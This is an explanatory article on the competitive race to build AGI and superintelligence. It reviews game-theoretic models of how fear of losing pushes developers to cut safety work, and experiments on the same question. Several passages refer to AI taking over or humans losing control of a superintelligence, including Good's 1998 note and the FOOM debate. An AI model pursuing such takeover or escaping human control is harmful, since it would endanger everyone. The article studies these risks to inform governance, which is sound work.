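# Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as sources of competitive pressure in AI development

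## What the race to AGI is and why it is called a collective action problem

The race to AGI is the competition among companies and states to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the economically and militarily relevant cognitive work that people do. Many people who build or govern AI think that whoever builds AGI first could gain a permanent lead. Anyone who thinks so has a reason to hurry, even if hurrying is dangerous and every competitor would be safer if they all went slowly. Social scientists call this kind of situation a collective action problem.

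Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, illustrated the problem in January 2026 at a World Economic Forum session in Davos called *The Day After AGI*. Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" than the one he predicts would be good, but would require some coordination between companies. Amodei conceded that he preferred Hassabis's longer timelines to his own, according to *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*, a news report on the session. The podcast The AI Daily Brief quotes Amodei as saying that the reason not to slow down is that "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace." He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis. SmarterX, an AI company that blogged about the session, quotes him as "very confident" that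 the two of them could work that out.

These statements deserve some skepticism, because a chief executive loses nothing by saying he wants a slower pace, and Amodei was also arguing for export controls. But if both men meant what they said, two leading developers would prefer to go more slowly, and neither will do so alone.

### What counts as AGI, and what counts as winning

People define AGI in quite different ways. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers commissioned by the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its editors let each contributor choose a definition, and most had in mind a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above the human level, with some autonomy. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum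 (2025), uses a much more demanding definition, under which an AGI is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and domain, and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. A third term, transformative AI, means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever its abilities. Rendall and his co-authors think AGI could have consequences on that scale or larger. But a collection of narrow systems might transform an economy without any of them being general, and a general system might be underused for years while firms work out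 what to do with it.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ partly because people define it differently and partly because they disagree about the technology. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade, and Hassabis said "five to 10 years" at Davos (Fortune, 2026). A few scholars maintain that it has already arrived.

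The choice of definition matters because it sets the finish line of the race. By the loosest definition, somebody has already built AGI, and nobody dominates the world as a result, so reaching that point can't be what people fear. If the prize is superintelligence, AGI is only a milestone, and the winner is whoever improves its AI fastest after reaching it. If the prize is a transformed economy or army, building the system is perhaps half the work, and a country that builds it second but uses it first might come out ahead. Several contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues have a different finish line in mind, a weapon capability that AGI would make possible and that nobody has defined.

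Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get round this by defining the target as any AI powerful enough to give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow its holder to dominate the world. They want a definition like this because a race needs an outcome that counts as winning. There is no GDP race, they point out, since no level of GDP ends the competition. This seems right, but the definition makes the prize powerful by stipulation, so all the uncertainty is about whether any AI that people could actually build would qualify.

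### Shared losses, and contests that end

In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Overfishing is the textbook case. Each skipper earns more by landing more fish, whatever the other boats do, so the stock collapses and everyone ends up poor, even if no skipper is foolish or malicious.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the view, which they attribute to advocates of racing, that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. They illustrate this view with two rivals and made-up scores, of which only the order matters. Each rival gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the rival does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and each gets 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back.

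Competition alone does not create a collective action problem. Firms that race to release a better phone may exhaust themselves, but their customers gain, and the losers can usually try again the next year. The economist Robin Hanson considered what would make a race the last one in a 2008 blog exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined several firms working on the next lawnmower or mobile phone and asked how much better the best product would be than the second best. The wider the likely gap, the more each firm should worry that this round of competition will be its last.

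Hanson listed factors that widen the gap between competitors. Past wins may help a firm win again. A resource may be worth much more than it costs to seize and defend, giving the first to take it a further advantage. Quality may depend on a few crucial design choices, where luck or genius matters more than steady effort. The factors that narrow the gap are information leaks to competitors, shared standards, suppliers who profit along with the winner, antitrust law, and niches in which different products can each survive. Most consumer goods have many of these narrowing factors. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next effort. He also remarked that competitors share less when they think of themselves as first to the Holy Grail than when they think in terms of smooth payoffs.

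If the first to build AGI gains a lead that no one can overcome, second place is worth almost nothing, and a competitor will give up a great deal for a slightly better chance of coming first. If not, losing is much less frightening, because other countries can catch up or at least band together, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note.

### From Good to Bostrom

The idea that AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence dates back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also guessed that if people could build a machine of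 ordinary human intellect, an ultraintelligent one might cost only about twice as much, which would put superintelligence very close behind AGI.

Good wanted the machine built. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good's paper tend to leave out its opening sentence, which made human survival depend on building such a machine early. They also tend to omit his proviso that the machine would be the last invention we need make only if it were docile enough to tell us how to control it. The famous passages don't mention a race. Good wrote about international competition in 1998, when he was 82, in a biographical note to go with an award. He now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and thought that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over."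 Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it only after Good's death, among papers that his former assistant had kept. The note is hardly an argument, but it connects rivalry between states to a loss they would all share.

Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one project could pull that far ahead. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and plans to keep the best ones to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to believe in such a plan. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw early that computers could help people make better computer tools. Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools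 depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart the wrong comparison, because Engelbart's tools left the human brain that used them as it was. An AI able to rewrite its own design would be improving the very thing that does the improving. Hanson took him to be predicting that a single AI could go from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week, some twenty orders of magnitude of growth, far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate. Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind some years of ordinary progress to a critical point and a very fast climb after it, and that a climb of two years would serve his argument just as well. (Two years, Hanson replied, might give the rest of the world one year in which to notice the AI and destroy it.)

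Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether believing that a technology race is winner-take-all can make it so. Hanson warned against treating technologies as "total tech wars". He wrote that any large innovation can look like a war if you believe the other side wants total victory, and that such a war exists exactly when some substantial group believes it does. He added that governments have a long record of wasting money on technology races because they overrate the advantage of being first. Yudkowsky disliked the phrase and replied that whether a contest is winner-take-all depends on the technology, not on anyone's attitude. He described three possible landscapes. On smooth ground, no one gains a decisive lead even if nobody shares anything. On steep ground, one party pulls ahead by something like compound interest unless the parties share their advances. Where there are cliffs, one more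 discovery can give a single party the option of taking over the world even after everyone has tried to share. He said a belief in winner-take-all can be self-fulfilling only on steep ground, and he placed AI among the cliffs. Hanson asked for an argument to support that placement and was still asking for the core of one when the debate wound down.

Asked what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson pictured a ring on a pedestal with a dozen people around it. Despite his scepticism, he said he would grab the ring if he believed that no deal was possible, that someone else was about to take it, and that he would use it better than they would. In April 2026, after an attack on his home, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same image. In a post reproduced by PC Gamer (2026), he wrote that the ambition of "being the one to control AGI" has a "ring of power" dynamic and "makes people do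 crazy things."

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, puts Hanson slightly ahead on the side predictions that could be checked before superintelligence exists, though it allows for anything from a draw to a clear win for him. This is weak evidence on the main question, because any sudden jumps in AI capability would come later. Whether such jumps happen matters because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which covers a later round of the same dispute, gradual change would leave the outcome to the usual political and economic competition among many actors, and a single party would be unlikely to decide it.

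The vocabulary that most people now use for these worries, including "decisive strategic advantage", comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2008, Yudkowsky had already borrowed Bostrom's older term "singleton", which means a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

### The argument in six premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing or likely to. That is a case for running. To get from there to a collective action problem, one has to say something about risk and about who bears it. It also helps to separate how a lead grows from what a lead is good for, since a person can easily believe one and doubt the other. The fuller argument goes like this:

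1. Developers can build AGI and then superintelligence, perhaps soon.
2. An early lead will grow, or will at least last.
3. A lead of that kind gives its holder decisive power or wealth.
4. Rivals are trying to get there, or would try if they saw the chance.
5. Going faster means accepting more risk.
6. Much of that risk falls on everyone, including people who never joined the race.

If all six hold, each party has reason to hurry, though all would prefer a slower pace.

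Each of these premises has its doubters. The political scientist James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, rejects a strong form of premise 3. He expects countries with nuclear weapons to remain able to destroy one another whatever AGI does for either side. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, disputes premise 5. She thinks the dangerous period is a long, murky approach to AGI in which states misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Rendall and colleagues question premise 4, as they do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

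If these doubters are right, the conclusion is weakened less than one might expect, because fear of losing requires only a *belief* in premises 2 to 4. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a permanent lead will hurry even if the lead would not be permanent or the rival is not trying to gain one. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, makes the same point about war. Even if an AGI-enabled disarming strike is technically infeasible, the fear that a rival is close to being able to launch one could provoke an attack. Nor does the government need to be confident, since a modest probability that premise 1 is true is enough if the prize is large enough. Hanson made a similar point about his imaginary UberTool, saying that a tiny chance of such gains might tempt an investor.

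In the 2023 survey, more than half of the participants thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. This kind of expectation can lead people to accept premise 2, though it doesn't imply that one party would keep the gains.

Premises 5 and 6 differ in that they must be true, not just believed, for the hurry to do shared damage. If premise 5 is false, finishing early might be beneficial, as Good supposed in 1965. If premise 6 is false, the danger falls on whoever takes the risk, as it does on a firm that rushes out a bad product, and competitors have little to fear from somebody else's haste. A strong version of premise 6 also causes a problem for the argument. If the main danger is that people lose control of a superintelligence altogether, the winner loses too, and hurrying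 may not serve even the party that hurries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it doesn't. If they are right, racing is a mistake, and a well-informed competitor could stop without waiting for anyone's agreement.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that all the parties would prefer a slower pace. Hassabis and Amodei say they would. Others have reasons for wanting AGI sooner that are unrelated to competition. Cures and economic growth would arrive earlier, and some researchers think they can learn to control very capable systems only by studying them. A developer who accepts those reasons would not regard speed as a sacrifice. The people who bear the risk in premise 6, most of whom are not developers, may disagree.

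## How fear of losing leads developers to cut safety

A developer in a hurry can hire better people, buy more computers, or skip some of the safety work. The more the developer would mind losing, the more tempting it is to skip safety work. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this temptation, and a good deal of later work on AI races modifies it. The model assumes that the first AI will be very powerful, so it helps predict how competitors behave if they think the race is winner-take-all, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

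### A race in which caution costs points

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level.

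The number µ sets how much ability matters relative to recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If µ is 1, that point equals the largest possible gap in ability between teams. If µ is 10, the point is small compared with the usual differences in ability, so teams have much less reason to give up safety for it.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity", and this is where the winner-take-all assumption enters. At e = 0, nobody minds losing. At e = 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster. The word suggests hatred, but a team that wished its rivals well would also have a high e if it expected the winner to keep everything. (A team that would rather see a disaster than a rival's triumph would have an e above 1, which the model leaves out.)

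Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position. In equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team shave a tiny amount ε off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to move when the gain equals the cost:

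se/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity means less safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 1/4. The teams face a collective action problem, because if both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time but its expected payoff would double to 1/2.

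### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
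| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |
| 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3/5 | 13/18 | 43/64 |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which most people would not expect. The numbers are not forecasts, since nobody knows what µ is for AI.

Under private information, a team with capability x chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. A weak team knows it will seldom win, and its own lack of precautions can hurt it only if it wins. It therefore cuts safety a lot, and stronger teams have to cut some too to stay ahead. With two teams and e = 1, the formula gives s = x/2. If µ is also 1, the strongest possible team chooses 1/2, the same level every team chose under ignorance, and weaker teams choose less.

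Under public information, the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two teams. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, winning is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gives up once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e, and the leader has no reason to go lower. If the two teams are equally capable, each can win by being slightly less safe than the other, so they undercut each other until safety reaches zero.

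Public information can make the race safer or more dangerous than private information, depending on the parameters. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, public information is safer. With e = 1 and µ = 5, the risk is about 19% under public information and 5% under private information. Public information is riskier when ability matters that much because the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in ability. Under private information, it is dangerous only if every team is weak, which is rare.

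More teams usually make a race more dangerous, but by the same reasoning they can make it safer under private information, because a weak team is then less likely to win. At e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ is above about 3.8, and at µ = 5 the risk is roughly 1% with five teams and 3% with two. In the other two conditions, adding teams never reduces the risk.

### Luck, and disasters caused by the loser

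The team with the highest score always wins in this model, which seems unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to a race between two states through a parameter called decisiveness, m. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows without limit, the race approaches the original model. At m = 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time.

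Luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage. It also affects whether public information is riskier than private information. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier only when m is above 6. Below that, rivals who know they are close gain little by undercutting each other, so they raise their safety quickly as luck becomes more important, while states that know only their own capability respond more slowly. If this is right, advice on disclosure should depend on how predictable progress is. Openness would help early in research, when progress is uncertain, but might do harm near the end, when everybody knows what remains to be done.

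Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a historical case in which secrecy made a race worse. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake, in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. South Africa's nuclear programme, by contrast, stayed hidden, and no rival raced to match it. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the model's mechanisms, so the cases don't test the model.

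They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A biological weapons laboratory, for example, can leak even if its state is behind. If the loser's precautions matter too, some of the benefit of each state's caution goes to its rival, so each state is less cautious. In their simulations, the risk rises steadily as the loser's share of responsibility for safety increases from zero to half, so the original model was too optimistic on this point.

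### Staying out of the race

Unlike Armstrong's teams, a real developer can decline to compete, and one might expect it to if the race is dangerous enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy risky technologies, partly supports this. It finds that if the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard refrains from using the technology unless it catches up.

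*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk goes up. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago news article about the paper, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

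Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, among others, argue that a competitor who understood the danger could simply stop. Stopping prevents the disasters a firm would have caused itself, but not those caused by others. If many others are racing, stopping reduces the danger only a little, and the firm gives up any chance of winning. The argument for stopping alone is therefore much stronger for one of two competitors than for one of ten.

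### Races with more than one step

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once for the whole race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) splits the race into many rounds. A safe player advances one step per round and pays a small cost. An unsafe player advances s steps per round, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Here s stands for speed and is greater than 1. The probability of the setback is p for a player that is unsafe in every round. Players earn some income from intermediate products each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize.

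In a short race, the prize is most of what players stand to gain. Two players share it whether both are safe or both are unsafe. Unsafe players reach it s times as fast, but each has a probability p of losing its winnings. The players as a group therefore do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which makes unsafe play much harder to displace. In Han et al.'s model, where players tend to copy whoever is doing well, safe play spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han et al. call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain from safety but unsafe play takes over.

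Below 0.33, unsafe play is better for the players as a group, and Han and his co-authors conclude that regulation there would do harm. I would not apply that conclusion to AGI, because they measure welfare by the competitors' average payoff. If bystanders bear much of the risk, safety could become worthwhile at a much lower threshold.

Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let firms watch one another and respond. Firms in these models do not choose a level of safety separately, because the danger comes from advancing the technology. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that can stop for good at any time. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models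 firms that can slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high, and in between either can happen. Holding back is harder if firms can hide their newest systems for a while before releasing them.

Information about rivals lowers the risk in these newer models but raises it in Armstrong's, because the models differ in what developers learn and whether they can respond to it. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make one irrevocable choice, so they cannot reward restraint or respond when a rival abandons it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see what their rivals are doing in time to react. Real developers choose repeatedly, which makes the newer models more realistic, but only if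 developers can observe one another's work well enough.

### When unsafe products lose customers

One objection is that a company that skimps on safety should lose business to one that doesn't, because people avoid products that hurt them. Armstrong's model excludes this possibility because it has no customers and assumes that safety always slows development.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power (compute) and divide it between performance and safety. A parameter θ describes how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. If θ is high, there is a large "safety tax", and if it is low or negative, the tax is small or absent. The latter may be the case when the market counts only safe systems as good ones. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that drove well but crashed often. Jensen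 and colleagues acknowledge that the tax can return even here, because a car that drives itself on city streets as well as on highways is more useful but harder to keep equally safe.

In the many-round model of Han and colleagues, the length of the race strongly affects whether developers play safe. In the main example, the final prize is worth 10,000 and each round's products earn 4. The prize therefore averages 100 per round over 100 rounds, far more than the products earn, but only 0.01 per round over a million rounds. With a speed of 1.5 and a setback probability of 0.6, unsafe play prevails in the short race and safe play in the long one. A higher chance of getting caught also discourages unsafe play in the long race.

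Customers give a company reason to make its products safe when they can detect the danger, when they are the ones harmed, and when the company needs their money more than it needs to be first. These conditions probably hold for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a coding agent that deletes files, but they do not hold for a flaw that appears only in a much more capable system, or for harm to people who never bought anything. A company that believes AGI is two years away also has less reason to care about its customers' loyalty than one that expects to sell software for decades.

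### Compute prices, sanctions and rewards

Jensen and colleagues find that raising the price of compute, the main input, improves safety only if θ > α/β, where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra compute. Suppose a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance. The additional safety work helps, but the improved performance makes the system harder to secure. If θ is above the threshold, the second effect is larger, so a higher compute price makes everyone safer, whereas below the threshold it reduces safety. In their main example, α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. The paper offers little evidence on which side of the threshold AI falls, and its results come from solving the model numerically at many parameter values, without a general proof.

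They also considered subsidies. A big enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals cannot keep up and it can afford to spend on safety. This assumes the developer only wants to win. If it also valued a more powerful AI for its own sake, it might spend the money on performance. Smaller subsidies can backfire, even when they go to a developer who is somewhat more safety-conscious than the rest, because the others cut safety to stay competitive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about helping cautious developers. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. Both results could be correct, because a subsidy makes a developer more threatening to its rivals, while a commitment to caution makes it less threatening.

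Competitors might also discipline one another. In the model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a safe player can give up some of its own speed to slow down a rival that has played unsafe, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, or to speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Sanctions reduce unsafe play in the dilemma zone, even when the punisher loses as much speed as the offender. Where the risk is low, effective sanctions also suppress gambles that would have benefited the group. Rewards avoid that problem, but they usually reduce unsafe play less in the dilemma zone, unless the recipient gains much more speed than the rewarder loses. The paper therefore favours rewards when the size of the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. This advice is awkward for AGI,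 because people disagree about the size of the risk and a mistake in one direction may be irreversible.

### What people do in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with human players, whereas all the results above concern players who calculate or imitate as the modellers specify. Pairs of participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more at once. Each unsafe choice raised a participant's own chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

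Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had just made one. The researchers had also predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict how they played either.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers found both this effect and the reaction to the opponent's choice in analyses they devised after their original predictions failed, so both findings need to be replicated. The experiment also left out the risk to others that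 makes AGI races worrying, because an unsafe choice could cause a setback only for the participant who made it.

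## When two rivals speed up and when both can hold back

The competitors in the previous section could choose any level of caution. A simpler kind of model has two countries, usually the United States and China, and each either speeds up or holds back. Such a model cannot predict how much safety either country will give up, but it makes it easier to see whether an agreement to hold back could last. That depends mostly on which of two games the countries are playing.

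Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it. In the usual story, the police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent. Promising each other silence doesn't help, because a suspect who believes the other's promise still does better by breaking their own.

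In the dilemma described earlier, each country scored 3 if both held back, 2 if both raced, 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. Lowering the 4 to 2.5 turns the dilemma into a coordination game. A country that expects its rival to hold back will now want to do the same, since 3 is more than 2.5, but a country that expects its rival to race will still race, since 2 is more than 0. Both outcomes are stable equilibria, but both countries prefer the one in which they hold back. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma and think the race to superintelligence has this form.

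In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals need penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating to keep an agreement, whereas in a coordination game each side needs only to be confident that the other is complying.

To find out which game a competitor is in, one could ask what it would do if it knew that everyone else had stopped. Hassabis got nearly this question at Davos, when he was asked whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. He said "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). One would expect these answers from players in a coordination game, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would give them too, because it gains if its rivals believe it and stop.

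### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when two rival countries both speed up and when both can hold back. In the model, exactly one country will develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that diverts resources from reducing risk, without knowing the other's choice. The first country to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below 1/2. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from catastrophes such as misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

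Suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the gain from racing: the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second.

If the rival accelerates, the country suffers c whatever it does, so accelerating brings the gain from racing without adding to the harm. In this model, therefore, a country does best to accelerate whenever its rival does, however terrible the catastrophe. The size of c matters only to a country that expects its rival to hold back. If the gain from racing exceeds c, that country accelerates anyway, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it holds back, and the game is a coordination game.

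Let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The gain from racing is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives a country's expected payoff for two values of c and for a case where second place is worth 60.

| What the country does | B = 20, c = 10 | B = 20, c = 25 | B = 60, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, as does its rival | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Accelerates alone | 66 | 51 | 78 |
| Holds back alone | 34 | 19 | 62 |
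| Accelerates, as does its rival | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Coordination game |

When the expected loss from catastrophe (c) is 10 and the value of finishing second (B) is 20, accelerating alone beats mutual restraint by 66 to 60. Raising c to 25 makes mutual restraint the better outcome. So does raising B to 60 with c still at 10, because that halves the gain from racing, before subtracting c, from 16 to 8. Believing that the race is winner-take-all therefore encourages racing, because it makes B look small.

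Even if the two countries escape the dilemma, both may still race out of mistrust. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is the better choice when q is greater than the gain from racing divided by c. With a gain of 16, q must exceed 64% when c is 25, but only 16% when c is 100. A greater danger therefore reduces the trust needed, though in this model a country certain that its rival will race never holds back.

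In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. Suppose each firm would want to stop at once if its rival did. If trust is low, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second.

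Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries agree about the size of the risk. If instead one government puts c at 10 and the other puts it at 25, and each knows the other's view, the less worried government accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried one would have liked to hold back, but it knows its rival will accelerate, so it does too. Convincing only one government that AGI is dangerous therefore does not change the outcome, at least in this model.

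### Choosing again every round

Countries can revise their plans. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose again every round. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. Once it arrives, the game ends with the payoffs above.

Repetition allows for threats. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both countries hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Take the case with c at 10, which is a prisoner's dilemma when the countries play it once, and ignore any income they earn before AGI arrives. Keeping the agreement is worth 60. A country that breaks it collects the gain of 16 only if AGI arrives in that very round, which has probability 1 − p. After that its rival is accelerating too and the advantage is gone, but the cost of 10 will fall due whenever AGI arrives. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth 60 − 10 + 16(1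 − p), and keeping it is better if

16(1 − p) < 10, or p > 0.375.

The expected gain from cheating is 1.6 at p = 0.9 and 8 at p = 0.5. Both are below the cost of 10, so the agreement holds. At p = 0.25 the gain rises to 12, and the agreement collapses. Cheating becomes more attractive as AGI gets nearer because the race may be over before the other side can respond.

A round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has cheated and to react. If that takes a month, the chance that AGI arrives in that time is probably small until very late in the race. If it takes two years, that chance threatens the agreement much earlier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate what a cheat can gain from such a delay. In their model, two firms have agreed to go no faster than safety research, which advances at a fraction g of their top speed. A firm that secretly races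 for a time L before its rival finds out gains a lasting lead of L(1 − g). If g is one half and the firm races undetected for six months, its lead equals three months of work at top speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased systems could shorten the delay.

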